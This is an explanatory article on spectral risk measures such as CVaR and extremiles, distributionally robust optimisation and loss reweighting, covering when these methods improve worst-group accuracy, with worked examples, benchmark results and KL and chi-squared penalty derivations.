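# Spectral risk measures and loss reweighting: when they improve worst-group performance

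## Average loss, worst-off groups and reweighted training

Most machine-learning training procedures measure how wrong the model is on each training example and adjust the model until the average of these losses stops falling. A model trained this way can be accurate overall and still fail on a small part of the data, such as a rare kind of patient or a dialect that appears in few of the training texts.

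One family of remedies weights the average loss toward the examples or groups on which the model does worst. Spectral risk measures, the general form of this idea, sort the losses by size and take a weighted sum in which a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. The best known is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which comes from quantitative finance and averages only the worst fraction of the losses. Researchers disagree about whether such weighting improves a model's accuracy on its worst-off group, partly because they confuse quantities that can change independently.

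### Losses and mistakes

The loss ℓᵢ(w) is a number that measures how wrong a model with parameters w is on the i-th of n training examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the w that minimises the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w). In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023) point out that the mean is only one possible choice of rule for turning n losses into a single number. They call any such rule a risk functional.

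Users of a classifier usually care about how often it is wrong. The zero-one loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so its average is the error rate. Standard training methods cannot minimise it because they follow the slope of the loss, and the zero-one loss has zero slope wherever its slope is defined, as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) explains. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, which *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) describes as a relaxation, an upper bound or an approximation of the zero-one loss. The usual surrogate for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. After training, a threshold turns the model's score into a decision.

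Minimizing the expected value of a well-chosen surrogate loss also minimizes the error rate, but this guarantee applies only to the best possible function. Among other functions, one with a lower surrogate loss can have a higher error rate. This can happen with two models that classify the same ten examples into two classes. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it makes no mistakes, and its average cross-entropy is 0.67. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine examples and 0.40 on the tenth, so it makes one mistake, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.10. ERM therefore selects B. Methods that reweight the losses are subject to the same mismatch because they also use the surrogate during training.

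### What an average hides

Researchers divide the data into groups to describe where a model performs poorly. Commonly, each group is one combination of a label and some attribute of the input. If the task is to tell blond hair from other hair and the attribute is gender, the four groups are non-blond women, blond women, non-blond men and blond men. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports their shares in a widely used set of celebrity photographs as 44%, 14%, 41% and 1%. Worst-group accuracy is the model's test accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

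Suppose 100 of 1,000 test examples come from one minority group, and a model gets half of those wrong and everything else right. It makes 50 mistakes, so its overall accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is 50%. A second model that is 95% accurate on every group has the same overall accuracy. The smaller the group, the less errors on it lower the average. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a model can get every example in it wrong and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy.

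The failure on the minority group lowers average accuracy further when that group makes up more of the test data. This is a case of subpopulation shift, in which the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes the training data as a mixture Σ α_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of examples within group g and α_g is the group's share. The test data are Σ β_g P_g, where the shares β_g are unknown during training. If the minority group in the example above grows from 10% to half of the data, the first model's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%. It cannot fall below 50% for any mix, because the accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any subpopulation shift, provided that the right groups have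 been identified and the distribution of examples within each group stays the same.

Yang and colleagues distinguish several ways in which such a shift arises. An attribute may predict the label in the training data but not in the test data (a spurious correlation), or some attributes or classes may be rare in training. They also include attributes that are missing from the training data. Reweighting cannot help in that case because there are no examples of the group to weight.

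Worst-group accuracy also has limits as a measure. It depends on how the groups are defined, so the same model can score well under one grouping and poorly under another. After training more than 10,000 models, Yang and colleagues found that gains in worst-group accuracy trade off against other measures, including worst-case precision (precision is how often the model is right when it assigns a given class).

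### Weights on examples and weights on groups

Weighted training replaces the plain average with Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(w), where the weights qᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. ERM is the case in which every qᵢ equals 1/n. Each training step moves the parameters against Σ qᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(w), where the gradient ∇ℓᵢ(w) points in the direction that raises the loss on example i fastest. Doubling an example's weight doubles its contribution to this sum, but that has little effect if the model already fits the example almost perfectly, because its gradient is then close to zero.

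Weights can apply to single examples or to whole groups. With group weights, every example in a group gets an equal share of the group's total, so if group k has n_k examples and total weight g_k, each example gets g_k/n_k. Example weights are far more flexible. Mehta and colleagues note that weighting single examples is formally a subpopulation shift in which every data point is its own subpopulation.

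Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, argue that a very broad family of reweightings can prepare a model for test distributions that will never occur, and they use named groups to keep the family realistic. Naming the groups requires knowledge that the training data may not contain. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, repeats a known result that two causal models can generate the same training distribution but differ in which feature stays reliable after a shift, so it is impossible in general to tell from the training data alone which correlations are spurious.

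### Fixed weights and weights that follow the losses

The oldest method sets the weights in advance. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces it to Shimodaira's 2000 work on covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs differs between training and test data but the relation between input and label stays the same. Importance weighting multiplies the loss at input x by p_te(x)/p_tr(x), the density of x in the test data divided by its density in the training data. An input twice as common in the test data as in the training data therefore counts double. Because these ratios can become very large, Shimodaira also proposed raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives ERM and 1 gives the full correction. A later variant changes the denominator to (1 − λ)p_tr(x) + λp_te(x), which keeps every weight at or below 1/λ.

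Importance weighting in this form requires an estimate of the test distribution. When only the groups are known, a common substitute is to give every group the same total weight. With K groups and n_k examples in group k, each example in that group gets weight 1/(K n_k) (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*). For two groups of 900 and 100 examples, each minority example counts nine times as much as a majority example. The weights depend only on group sizes, so a small group gets the same extra weight whether the model's loss on it is low or high.

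Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lets the weights respond to the losses instead. It is a game between a learner, who chooses the parameters w, and an imaginary adversary, who chooses the weights q from a permitted collection called the uncertainty set:

minimise over w the maximum over q in the uncertainty set of Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(w).

Formally, the learner chooses a model first, and the adversary then picks the worst weights for that model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a review of the field, stresses that the adversary can adapt to the learner's choice but not vice versa. In training, the two alternate, with the adversary shifting weight towards whatever currently has high loss and the learner then taking a step that lowers the reweighted loss.

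Everything depends on what the adversary may do. Take four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, whose plain average is 0.65.

- An adversary with no restrictions puts all the weight on the last example, for a reweighted loss of 2.0.
- If no example may count more than double its normal share, the best the adversary can do is to split the weight between the two largest losses, which gives 1.15. This is CVaR with a tail of one half.
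- If the adversary may only move weight between two named groups, say the first and last examples against the middle two, the answer is the higher of the two group averages, 1.05. Training against this adversary is called group DRO.

An adversary confined to uniform weights gives back ERM.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that training with the right fixed weights can reach the DRO solution when the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and some technical conditions hold. But finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem anyway. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. This proves that the two methods can differ, but not how much they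 differ on real data.

The procedure directly lowers the reweighted training loss. The tail of the test loss, meaning the average loss over the worst-handled part of new data, is a separate quantity and can stay high when the training tail is low. Worst-group accuracy is a third quantity. It is based on mistakes rather than losses, and the worst-off group need not coincide with the highest-loss examples, since every group contains easy and hard cases.

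### Three standard test beds

Much of the evidence comes from three datasets, which later work uses in the form Sagawa and colleagues gave them. Each has an attribute that predicts the correct label for most training examples but the wrong label for a small group. The accuracies in the table come from Sagawa and colleagues, who trained networks with ERM and standard settings until the networks fitted the training data.

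| Test bed | Training examples | Smallest training group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA hair colour | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word (0.7%) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model can classify most of the training pictures correctly from the background alone. They balanced the backgrounds within each class in the validation set (the data used to choose between models) and the test set, to get steadier estimates for the rare groups. Not every version has a balanced validation set.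 *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists one with only 13 waterbirds on land, so one picture changes that group's accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. According to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond. A model that answered "not blond" for every man would be right about 98% of the men but wrong about every blond man.

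MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers often wrote contradictions using words such as "no" and "never". In the training set, 76% of pairs with such a word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. The smallest group consists of pairs whose second sentence contains a negation but still follows from the first.

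The models in the table classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group, so the gaps do not come from a failure to learn the training data. The ERM figures also depend on tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned plain ERM for worst-group accuracy on validation data, it reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, though only 67.6% on MultiNLI. A new method can therefore look much better or worse depending on how carefully researchers tuned the baseline. The datasets are still in use, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) includes Waterbirds and CelebA among its four benchmarks.

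### Three views

The work of Mehta and colleagues represents the view that training should put extra weight on the highest losses, which requires no group labels. Sagawa and colleagues recommend naming the groups and regularising strongly enough that the model does not fit its training data perfectly. Zhai and colleagues argue that reweighting changes little in models that do fit their training data perfectly, because these end up close to the models ERM would produce. These views differ on whether the tail of the error rate contains information that its average lacks, and on whether high losses indicate a neglected group or bad data. They also leave open whether weighting examples by their losses works better than balancing the data.

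## The case for weighting the highest losses without group labels

Giving a neglected group more weight requires knowing who belongs to it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, point out that developers of speech recognisers and translation systems often do not ask users for demographic information, and may not know in advance which groups need protection. The number of groups also grows quickly as attributes are combined, with ten yes-or-no attributes defining 1,024 combinations. A known method for testing a model reliably on every group needs a test set that grows in proportion to the number of groups, which *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) warns may be infeasible when the groups combine sex, age, race and other attributes.

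The alternative is to choose a minimum group size instead of listing the groups. If a model's average loss is low on the 10% of examples with the highest loss, it is at least as low on every group that makes up 10% or more of the data. This holds for groups that nobody recorded or thought of, and for groups that overlap.

### Weighting losses by rank

Write ℓ₍₁₎(w) ≤ … ≤ ℓ₍ₙ₎(w) for the n losses sorted from smallest to largest. A spectral risk is the weighted sum

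R_σ(w) = Σ σᵢ ℓ₍ᵢ₎(w), with 0 ≤ σ₁ ≤ … ≤ σₙ and Σ σᵢ = 1.

The list of weights σ is called the spectrum. Each weight is assigned to a loss rank rather than to a particular example, so an example's weight changes during training whenever its loss overtakes another example's loss.

The weights usually come from a function s(t) on the interval from 0 to 1, non-decreasing and with total area one, where t is the rank expressed as a fraction. As Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, explain, σᵢ is the area under s between (i − 1)/n and i/n, so one function supplies weights for a dataset of any size. The risk then takes the continuous form

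R_s = ∫₀¹ s(t) F⁻¹(t) dt,

where the quantile function F⁻¹(t) is the level that a share t of the losses does not exceed. The formula applies equally to a finite sample and to the population behind it.

Three families of spectra are common. CVaR at tail fraction α spreads all the weight evenly over the worst fraction α of losses. In the extremile, with parameter r ≥ 1, the weight rises as a power of the rank. In the exponential spectral risk, with parameter ρ > 0, it rises exponentially. Futures clearing houses have used the exponential spectral risk to model margin requirements. The table applies one member of each family to five losses: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.4.

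| Risk | s(t) | Weights, smallest loss first | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.800 |
| Extremile, r = 2 | r tʳ⁻¹ | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 1.224 |
| Exponential, ρ = 2 | ρe^(ρt)/(e^ρ − 1) | 0.077, 0.115, 0.171, 0.256, 0.381 | 1.244 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 1/α if t ≥ 1 − α, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.650 |

When r is a whole number, the extremile is the expected value of the largest of r losses drawn at random. With r = 2, the loss of 2.4 is the larger of the two in 9 of the 25 possible draws, which gives its weight of 0.36. Unlike the other two measures, CVaR gives no weight to examples outside the tail. In the table, training on CVaR would ignore the three smallest losses until one of them rose into the top two.

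### Why a larger loss never gets less weight

Mehta and colleagues prove that if each example's loss is a convex function of the parameters, so is the spectral risk. This depends on the weights being non-decreasing, so that larger losses get at least as much weight as smaller ones. For example, suppose the two losses are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Putting all the weight on the larger loss gives (|w| + 1)², which is convex and has its minimum at w = 0, where the two losses are equal. Putting all the weight on the smaller loss instead gives (|w| − 1)², which is not convex. It has minima at w = 1 and w = −1, and at each one the model fits one example perfectly but has a loss of 4 on the other.

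The same condition has an older justification in finance. In 1999 Artzner and colleagues proposed a set of requirements for any sensible measure of financial risk and called the measures that meet them coherent. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, restate these requirements for machine learning. Apart from a technical condition about limits, they are:

- If no loss falls, the risk does not fall.
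- Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- The risk is convex in the losses. Given the rule about multiplication, this is equivalent to requiring that the risk of two combined portfolios never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

Decreasing weights break the last rule. Suppose that portfolio A loses nothing in one scenario and 2 in another, while portfolio B does the reverse. If only the smaller loss counts, each portfolio has a risk of zero, but together they lose 2 in both scenarios, so their combined risk is 2. Williamson and Menon argue similarly that, without this rule, dividing a population more finely could by itself reduce the measured risk.

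Carlo Acerbi introduced spectral measures in 2002 as a coherent way to represent an investor's aversion to risk. The spectrum is the weight the investor gives to each level of loss. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases a general theory of worst-case risk on Acerbi's definition.

### The spectrum as a limit on an adversary

A spectral risk is also a form of DRO, in which an adversary reweights the data against the learner. Here the adversary holds a fixed list of weights, σ₁ to σₙ, and decides which example gets which. It may also average several such assignments. The set of weight vectors it can reach is the convex hull of the permutations of σ, which we can write as P(σ), and

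R_σ(w) = max over q in P(σ) of Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(w).

The reweighted loss is linear in q, so an average of several assignments never gives a higher loss than the largest among them, and the proof only needs to compare permutations. Take two examples with losses a ≤ b and two weights u ≤ v. Giving the larger weight to the larger loss yields ua + vb, and the opposite assignment yields va + ub. The first total exceeds the second by (v − u)(b − a), which is never negative. Swapping pairs in this way until the weights are in the same order as the losses therefore never lowers the total, so the sorted assignment is a maximum. For the five losses above, the extremile's weights give 1.224 in sorted order and 0.376 in reverse.

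Uniform weights are the average of all the permutations of σ, so they always belong to P(σ), and a spectral risk is never below the mean loss. The set is simpler to describe for CVaR, also called the superquantile. *Superquantiles at Work*, a review by Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022), writes CVaR as the highest reweighted loss when no example may count more than 1/α times its normal share. Under this cap, all the weight can go to any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, so CVaR is never below that group's average loss.

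### A bound for every sufficiently large group

Take any group with m of the n examples, where m/n ≥ α. Give each of its members the weight 1/m and everyone else zero. The reweighted loss is then the group's average loss. Since m ≥ αn, no weight exceeds 1/(αn), which is exactly the cap that defines CVaR. The adversary could therefore have chosen these weights, and the maximum over all its choices is at least as high:

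average loss of the group ≤ CVaR at α.

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) gives the version for whole populations, in which CVaR at α is the expected loss of the worst subpopulation with share α. In the five-loss example, no group of two or more examples can have an average loss above 1.65, but a single example can because its share is only 0.2.

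Other spectra give a similar but weaker guarantee, because every spectral risk is a mixture of CVaRs. Let c_k = k(σₙ₋ₖ₊₁ − σₙ₋ₖ), with σ₀ = 0. These numbers are non-negative because the spectrum never decreases, they sum to one, and

R_σ = Σ c_k · CVaR at k/n.

The extremile in the table is a weighted average of the means of the worst one, two, three, four and five losses. Those means are 2.4, 1.65, 1.233, 0.975 and 0.8, and their weights are 0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.20, which gives 1.224 as before.

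This value is lower than 1.65, so a general spectral risk does not itself bound the average loss of a group. It does so after a correction. Let C be the average of the m largest losses, which no group of m can exceed. Averages over fewer than m of the largest losses are at least C. If losses are never negative, as with cross-entropy, an average over k > m of the largest losses is at least (m/k)C. Putting these into the mixture gives

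average loss of a group of size m ≤ R_σ / (sum of the m largest weights).

For groups of two in the example, the mean gives a bound of 0.8/0.4 = 2.0, the extremile gives 1.224/0.64 = 1.91, and CVaR gives 1.65. A smooth spectrum therefore bounds the loss for groups of every size at once, but each bound is looser than the one from a CVaR set for that size.

Using CVaR still requires choosing α, which means guessing the size of the smallest group that matters instead of using group labels. Duchi and Namkoong regard the general choice of uncertainty set as an open question and suggest two rules of thumb. One is to divide the training data into five parts by the value of the outcome, hold out some of each part, and pick the setting with the lowest held-out loss on its worst part. The other is to use a small extra dataset from a subpopulation known to do worse than average.

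### How loose the bound can be

In a dataset of 1,000 examples where 100 have a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss of 0.1, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 5. If the 100 high-loss examples form one group, such as speakers of one dialect, this bound on worst-group loss is exact. If they are spread evenly over ten groups of 100, every group has an average loss of 0.59, and the bound is more than eight times too high. The losses are the same in both cases, so every spectral risk has the same value for both.

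Hashimoto and colleagues state that the bound is tight when losses vary much more between groups than within them. In the worst case for their method, a group with a low average loss has a small tail of very high losses, and training focuses on that group even though it was already well served. The bound can also be loose for the zero-one loss, they add, because the adversary can put all its weight on mistakes. Corrupted examples can have high losses too, and Laguel and colleagues assume that outliers were removed beforehand.

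The bound also compares a group's loss with CVaR on the same data. Using training results to bound the loss on new data requires the training value of the risk to be close to its population value. For a fixed model, Mehta and colleagues bound the expected squared gap between the two by a quantity proportional to (max s)²/n, if the losses do not have extremely heavy tails. The maximum of s is 1 for the mean and 1/α for CVaR, so the same bound on the gap requires 100 times as many examples for a 10% tail as for the mean. For models chosen by training, Laguel and colleagues prove that minimising CVaR on the sample approaches the best achievable population CVaR as n grows, if the losses are bounded and the set of models is not too large. Their theorem does not specify how large n must be.

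Gao and colleagues address a further uncertainty, namely that the distribution of losses is itself only partly known. They fix the spectrum and look for the highest spectral risk among all distributions that fit the available information. The spectral risk is linear in the quantile function, while some constraints, such as an exact variance, are linear in the distribution function but not convex in the quantiles. Their principle is to work in whichever of the two forms keeps the whole set of permitted distributions convex, and they derive conditions that identify the worst distribution in either form. They apply this to financial portfolios, not to classifiers, but one of the classical results that the theory recovers carries over directly. If all we know is the mean of the losses and an upper limit on their standard deviation, then

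R_s ≤ mean + standard deviation × √(∫₀¹ (s(t) − 1)² dt).

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the risk equals the mean plus ∫(s(t) − 1)(F⁻¹(t) − mean) dt. For CVaR, the square root equals √((1 − α)/α), which is 3 when α = 0.1. Together with the bound on groups, this implies that no group with at least a tenth of the population can have an average loss more than three standard deviations above the overall mean, whatever the shape of the loss distribution.

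A similar calculation bounds the effect of errors in the estimated losses. If the estimated quantiles differ from the true ones by a root-mean-square distance of at most ε, the estimated mean can be too low by up to ε and the estimated CVaR by up to ε/√α, which is about 3.2ε at α = 0.1.

### When the weighting changes the model

Duchi and Namkoong derive exact answers in two cases. In one, the task is to estimate a single number under squared loss, using data from groups with different centres and equal noise. If 90% of people are centred on 0 and 10% on 10, minimising the average loss gives 1. As α shrinks towards zero, the CVaR solution, which uses no group labels, moves towards 5, the value that minimises the expected loss of the worse-off group.

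In the other case, a linear regression model is correct for everyone and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. One set of coefficients then minimizes every quantile of the loss. A spectral risk never rises when these quantiles fall, so minimizing any spectral risk gives the same coefficients as minimizing the mean loss. With unlimited data, weighting the tail makes a difference only where the model cannot fit everyone equally well.

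Laguel and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to data in which 80% of the points followed one curve and 20% followed another. Minimising CVaR at α = 0.1 instead of the mean lowered the 95th percentile of the errors from 24.0 to 17.8, but it raised the average error from 7.2 to 10.6 and the 80th percentile from 9.7 to 13.9.

### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues made an early argument for the approach that concerned retraining. A service trains a model, users who get poor results leave, and the next model learns from those who stayed. In their formal version, group k has λ_k users in one round and

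λ_k · ν(R_k) + b_k

in the next, where R_k is the group's average loss, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and b_k is the number of newcomers. A group that the model serves badly shrinks, counts for less in the average, and gets even worse results from the next model.

An imbalance between groups can develop and grow even if they start out equal. Suppose two equally large groups sit at −1 and +1, the model fits a single number θ under squared loss, and a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays each round. At θ = 0 both groups have a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, θ, which is the overall mean, moves towards it, so that group's loss falls and the other's rises. The imbalance is then about 3/e ≈ 1.10 times as large in the next round, and it keeps growing.

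Hashimoto and colleagues propose a risk related to CVaR. The adversary may choose any weights whose chi-squared divergence from uniform is at most (1/α − 1)², where α is the smallest group's share. As Duchi and Namkoong explain, such a risk is the highest value over a set of CVaR mixtures, and hence over a set of spectral risks. In training, it ignores losses below a threshold and squares the amount by which other losses exceed it. The limit on divergence is larger than needed to single out the smallest group. If that group has a 20% share, weights that single it out have a divergence of at most 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, whereas the formula allows 16. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if this risk stays below a certain level in each round, the smallest group keeps its share and remains protected, although they concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

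A simulation with two clusters of users tested the argument. One straight boundary classified both clusters well, but the best boundary for either cluster alone classified only half of the other correctly. With ERM, accuracy on the minority collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With DRO, it stayed at about 80%.

In a second experiment, this time with human participants, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five different proportions. They asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype tweets using one of the systems, and from the answers they estimated how satisfaction and retention would develop over repeated rounds. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and the share of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85, with a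 slight decline for Standard American English. The experiment did not observe users leaving a real service. The workers' comments suggested that they especially valued the completion of slang, so part of the gain may reflect something that the training loss did not measure.

### Evidence on unlabelled groups

Duchi and Namkoong tested chi-squared DRO on a hidden minority in image data. They replaced up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten digits with typed ones, without marking in the training data which were typed. They then trained a linear classifier on features from a small neural network, limiting the size of the classifier's weights.

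| Typed digits in training | Error on typed digits, ERM | Error on typed digits, DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. These results are direct evidence about errors on an unlabelled group. The relative improvement was largest where the group was largest, but it varied across digits. With 1% typed digits, the error on typed nines fell from 10.73% to 5.81%, while the error on typed sixes did not change.

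Their experiment with photographs of 120 dog breeds is harder to interpret. They counted an answer as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five predictions. DRO raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%, but also raised overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. A method that gives up average performance to reduce the highest losses should not improve the average so much, and Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO also acted as a regulariser, meaning it reduced overfitting in general.

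Williamson and Menon provide less evidence for training without group labels than their theory might suggest. They apply CVaR to the average losses of known groups. The result ranges from the average over groups, when the tail fraction is one, to the loss of the worst-off group, when the tail is very small. The latter follows John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members. The label-free version is the special case that treats every example as its own group. In their main real-data experiment, on census records with gender as the group label, a smaller tail reduced the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified positive cases, with some loss of accuracy. When they treated nearly every person as a separate group, they reported only that the model's scores became more alike, which does not show that any particular group gained.

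*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) continues this line of work on recorded groups. It evaluates each component of a vector of errors with one coherent risk measure and combines the results with another, such as a mixture of the mean and CVaR.

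## Penalties and caps that keep the weights near uniform

An adversary that can set the weights freely will put nearly all the weight on a few examples, and the model then learns little from the rest. One way to prevent this is to cap how far the weights can move from uniform. Another is to allow unequal weights but penalize the adversary's objective for them.

CVaR sets a hard limit on each weight by capping it at 1/(αn). Another kind of hard limit keeps the weights in a ball around uniform, so that their divergence from uniform is at most some radius. The chi-squared risk that Hashimoto and colleagues proposed for services that lose users uses this second kind of limit.

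For the price, Mehta and colleagues write the adversary's problem as

maximise over q in the uncertainty set: Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(w) − ν D(q‖uniform).

The divergence D is zero for uniform weights and grows as the weights move away from them. The penalty is νD, where ν ≥ 0 is called the shift cost. As before, the learner minimises the adversary's maximum over w. At ν = 0 the penalty vanishes, and as ν grows the weights approach uniform and training approaches ERM. The penalty can also be combined with a hard limit on the weights by using the CVaR set, or the set P(σ) of any other spectrum, as the uncertainty set.

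The effective sample size, 1/Σ qᵢ², measures how concentrated the weights are. It equals n for uniform weights, m for equal weights on m examples, and 1 when a single example has all the weight. If the weights are fixed and the losses are independent with equal variance, the reweighted average has the same variance as a plain average over that many examples. A CVaR cap guarantees an effective sample size of at least αn, because Σ qᵢ² cannot exceed the largest weight.

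### The Kullback–Leibler penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from uniform weights is Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ). Suppose first that there is no cap. To find the best weights for fixed losses, add a multiplier λ for the condition that they sum to one and set the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero:

ℓᵢ − ν(log(n qᵢ) + 1) − λ = 0.

Since ν and λ are the same for every example, qᵢ must be proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/ν), and so

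qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/ν) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/ν).

Two examples whose losses differ by ν therefore have weights that differ by a factor of e, about 2.7. Substituting these weights back into the objective gives its value,

ν log( (1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/ν) ).

*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pair of formulas for weights within one part of the training data. Minimising this log-sum-exp value is called tilted ERM, with 1/ν as the tilt. The value approaches the mean loss as ν grows and the largest loss as ν falls to zero.

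With a CVaR cap, the solution keeps its exponential form below the cap:

qᵢ = min( 1/(αn), C exp(ℓᵢ/ν) ),

where the constant C makes the weights sum to one. The weight that the cap takes from the highest losses goes to the remaining examples, in proportion to their exponentials.

### The chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence from uniform weights is n Σ (qᵢ − 1/n)². Expanding the square turns this into n Σ qᵢ² − 1, so

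chi-squared divergence = n / (effective sample size) − 1.

A chi-squared penalty thus directly penalizes a small effective sample size. Restricting the weights to a chi-squared ball of radius ρ is the same as requiring an effective sample size of at least n/(1 + ρ).

Setting the derivative to zero now gives ℓᵢ − 2νn(qᵢ − 1/n) − λ = 0. Summing over the examples shows that λ is the mean loss, so

qᵢ = 1/n + (ℓᵢ − mean) / (2νn).

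The weights rise linearly with the loss, where KL weights rise exponentially. Substituting them back gives a value of

mean + variance / (4ν).

Training with this penalty minimises the average loss plus a term that grows with the spread of the losses. The formulas hold as long as none of these weights is negative or above a cap. No weight is negative if ν is at least half the difference between the mean loss and the smallest loss. If ν is smaller, the adversary gives the lowest losses zero weight.

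The table shows both penalties applied to the five losses used earlier: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.4. Their mean is 0.8 and their variance is 0.716. The cap of 0.5 is the CVaR cap for α = 0.4.

| Adversary | Weights, smallest loss first | Effective sample size | Reweighted loss | Value after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| KL, ν = 10 | 0.186, 0.188, 0.191, 0.201, 0.234 | 5.0 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
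| Chi-squared, ν = 1 | 0.130, 0.140, 0.160, 0.210, 0.360 | 4.2 | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| KL, ν = 1, cap 0.5 | 0.088, 0.097, 0.119, 0.196, 0.500 | 3.1 | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| KL, ν = 1 | 0.064, 0.071, 0.086, 0.142, 0.637 | 2.3 | 1.71 | 1.24 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4, no penalty | 0, 0, 0, 0.500, 0.500 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The same ν has different effects under the two penalties. Near uniform weights, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so a KL penalty with coefficient ν acts like a chi-squared penalty with coefficient ν/2. Farther from uniform, the penalties behave differently because the KL penalty's exponential weights concentrate much faster.

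### A fixed price and a fixed limit during training

For any one set of losses, a penalty on divergence from uniform weights and a limit on that divergence can produce the same weights. In the table, the chi-squared penalty with ν = 1 gives a divergence of 0.179, and an adversary limited to that divergence would choose the same weights. Because the losses change during training, a fixed penalty and a fixed limit that match at one step may not match at later ones.

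If the model improves until every loss is a tenth of what it was, the adversary in the ball still gives the worst example a weight of 0.36, because only the relative sizes of the losses matter under a hard limit. With a penalty coefficient of 1, moving weight now increases the weighted loss by less relative to the penalty, so that example gets a weight of 0.216. A fixed penalty coefficient therefore brings the weights back to uniform as the model comes close to fitting all its training data, whereas a fixed limit lets them stay as unequal as they were.

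This is also why a penalised risk is not coherent in the financial sense. Coherence requires the risk to grow tenfold when every loss grows tenfold. With a fixed penalty coefficient, the risk grows by more than that unless all the losses are equal.

### Penalties with a general spectrum

For other spectra the adversary must respect the whole list σ₁ ≤ … ≤ σₙ, and there is usually no single formula for the weights. Mehta and colleagues show that the problem reduces to isotonic regression, which means fitting the closest non-decreasing sequence to a list of numbers. With the chi-squared penalty, the steps are:

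1. Sort the losses and compute aᵢ = ℓ₍ᵢ₎ − 2nνσᵢ for each rank.
2. Find the non-decreasing sequence c₁ ≤ … ≤ cₙ with the smallest squared distance to the aᵢ.
3. Give the example at rank i the weight (ℓ₍ᵢ₎ − cᵢ)/(2nν).

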